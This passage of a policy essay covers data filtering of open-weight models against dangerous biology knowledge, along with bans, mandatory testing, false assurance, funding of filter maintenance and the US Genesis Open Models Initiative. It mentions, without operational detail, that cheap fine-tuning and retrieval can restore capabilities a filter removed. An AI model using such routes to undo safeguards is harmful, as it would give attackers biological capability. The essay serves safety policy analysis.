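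A ban in one country would not keep the models from attackers, who could download them from another. A narrower ban on business use would be even less effective. Amodei points out that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about malicious users, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. A ban could also slow work on safeguards, since researchers need weights they can modify. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

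Mandatory testing could effectively ban the most capable open-weight models. If regulators required a model to stay harmless after fine-tuning and no safeguard could achieve that, its developer could not publish it. Better tamper resistance is therefore more valuable to open-weight developers if strict rules are coming, because it might be the only way they can keep publishing highly capable models.

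### What if the biological risk is overstated?

People who doubt the biological risk can point to OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. The models it tested answered long written questions very well but fell far short of human experts at tasks such as debugging laboratory protocols. The NVIDIA letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If language models give attackers little practical help, a filter removes useful medical information and prevents little harm.

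Other results from the same period are less reassuring. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the best models came within five percentage points of the estimated human expert score on the test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting. The two findings come from different tests, neither of which involved a laboratory, so they don't show how much help a novice would get. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

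Nobody can recall published weights, so developers of leading models have good reason to filter their training data despite the uncertainty. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a developer can correct its mistakes. For a weak model, the filtering isn't justified, because it would certainly remove useful biology and would reduce the risk by close to zero.

### When a free filter becomes compulsory

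Once a filter is free, platforms, funders and regulators may start to ask why a developer has not used it. Using the filter could then become a minimum requirement, and the developers it was meant to help would find that requirement hardest to meet.

A free filter still takes processor time. For a 1-billion-parameter model, a filtering requirement could more than double the processor-hours needed, although such a model probably poses very little risk. A developer working in a language other than English might have to run an English filter that misses most of the relevant text. A firm that only fine-tunes models could not comply without a suitable filtered base model.

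A requirement could avoid most of these problems by specifying a result instead of a tool. A developer whose unfiltered model scored below a set level on a shared test would already comply. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a similar approach, with tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of the release. The shared test would have to be cheap to run, or it would itself become a barrier to entry.

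False assurance is a more serious danger because it could increase the risk. Suppose a company has a model that scores 95 in the example, and without the free filter it would have kept the weights private. Instead, it applies the filter, gets a low result on a public biology test and publishes the weights. If fine-tuning and a search tool bring the score back up to 90, the highest score among public models rises from 80 to 90 because the filter made the company confident enough to publish.

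Influential summaries of the research could encourage this mistake. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning dangerous capabilities as post-training methods did. That comparison is less impressive given that the longest of these attacks cost about $50 in computing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is more careful, since it praises filtering but also warns about retrieval. O'Brien has also come to think filtering alone is insufficient.

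Developers who use the same filter also share its mistakes. If the filter misses a type of document, every model trained with it may learn from those documents, and an attack that works on one model may work on the rest. The maintainers could fix the filter for future models, but nobody could fix the models already published.

### Who has paid, and who would maintain it

Much of the open work so far has come from public and non-profit organisations, including EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Safety. Companies have contributed in kind, Zyphra with its web corpus and Meta with Llama. In July 2026 Thinking Machines announced that it would soon offer safety grants for work with Tinker.

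The large companies have a reason to contribute more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, closed-model developers often adopt techniques and safety practices that others first developed on open-weight models, so they benefit from public research without having to fund it. Casper and colleagues call the science of open-weight risk management a collective good that will take collective effort, but find that developers currently have little incentive to be open about their work on it.

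These projects paid for research, but a filter that developers rely on needs upkeep. Someone has to add languages, update the vocabulary, respond to new attacks and check applications for restricted material. The $410,000 a year estimated above is less than EleutherAI's $476,000 pretraining contract, but a maintainer would need that money every year, and research grants usually end.

A government institute could probably do this best, because it can employ biologists with security clearances and keep hazardous examples private. But foreign developers may not trust a filter they cannot inspect, and a new government could close the programme. A non-profit would work more easily with developers in other countries but would depend on donors. An industry body could draw on its members' money and expertise, though small developers might reasonably worry about a standard written by their largest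 competitors.

### The Genesis Open Models Initiative

The US government already has a programme that could supply some of these goods. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative on 7 August to produce open-weight models for science, which it describes as "a shared public asset". Its listed fields include biology. The first model, Genesis-Science-1, will begin with work such as modernising scientific code, running simulations and studying materials.

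The government is not paying for everything. Arcee AI, an American company that builds open-weight models, will secure the compute, curate the training data and train the model, according to its *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*. Scientists at the national laboratories will supply material, design evaluations and check the results. Universities, companies and non-profits can apply to contribute, with new deadlines expected every three months. The U.S. Department of Energy offers those it selects credit in the technical report and early access for evaluation, but does not mention payment.

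The planned release consists of the weights, a technical report and demonstration material. The programme's public description does not mention a biosecurity filter. The five stages of application review cover scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness for evaluation, technical integration and final selection. None is explicitly a check for hazardous biology, although reviewers could include one under "handling". The U.S. Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* states that institutions running the model must still provide their own permissions, audit logs and deployment controls. A national laboratory can do that, but its controls will not apply to anyone else who downloads the weights.

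A biology filter would be especially useful to this initiative because it is collecting specialised scientific text for pretraining and midtraining. The initiative invites outsiders to submit tests and held-out evaluations, so a biosecurity group could submit a test of proxy knowledge. A training-data filter has no obvious submission category, but the wider Genesis Mission already has a U.S. Department of Energy team that makes open tools and benchmarks, including some for safety.

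If the department had Arcee filter this text and published the results, small developers would get a documented base model for scientific work and evidence about filtering from a model that people use. The model's usefulness to them would depend on its size. Arcee's largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters, and many of them could not afford to fine-tune a model that big.
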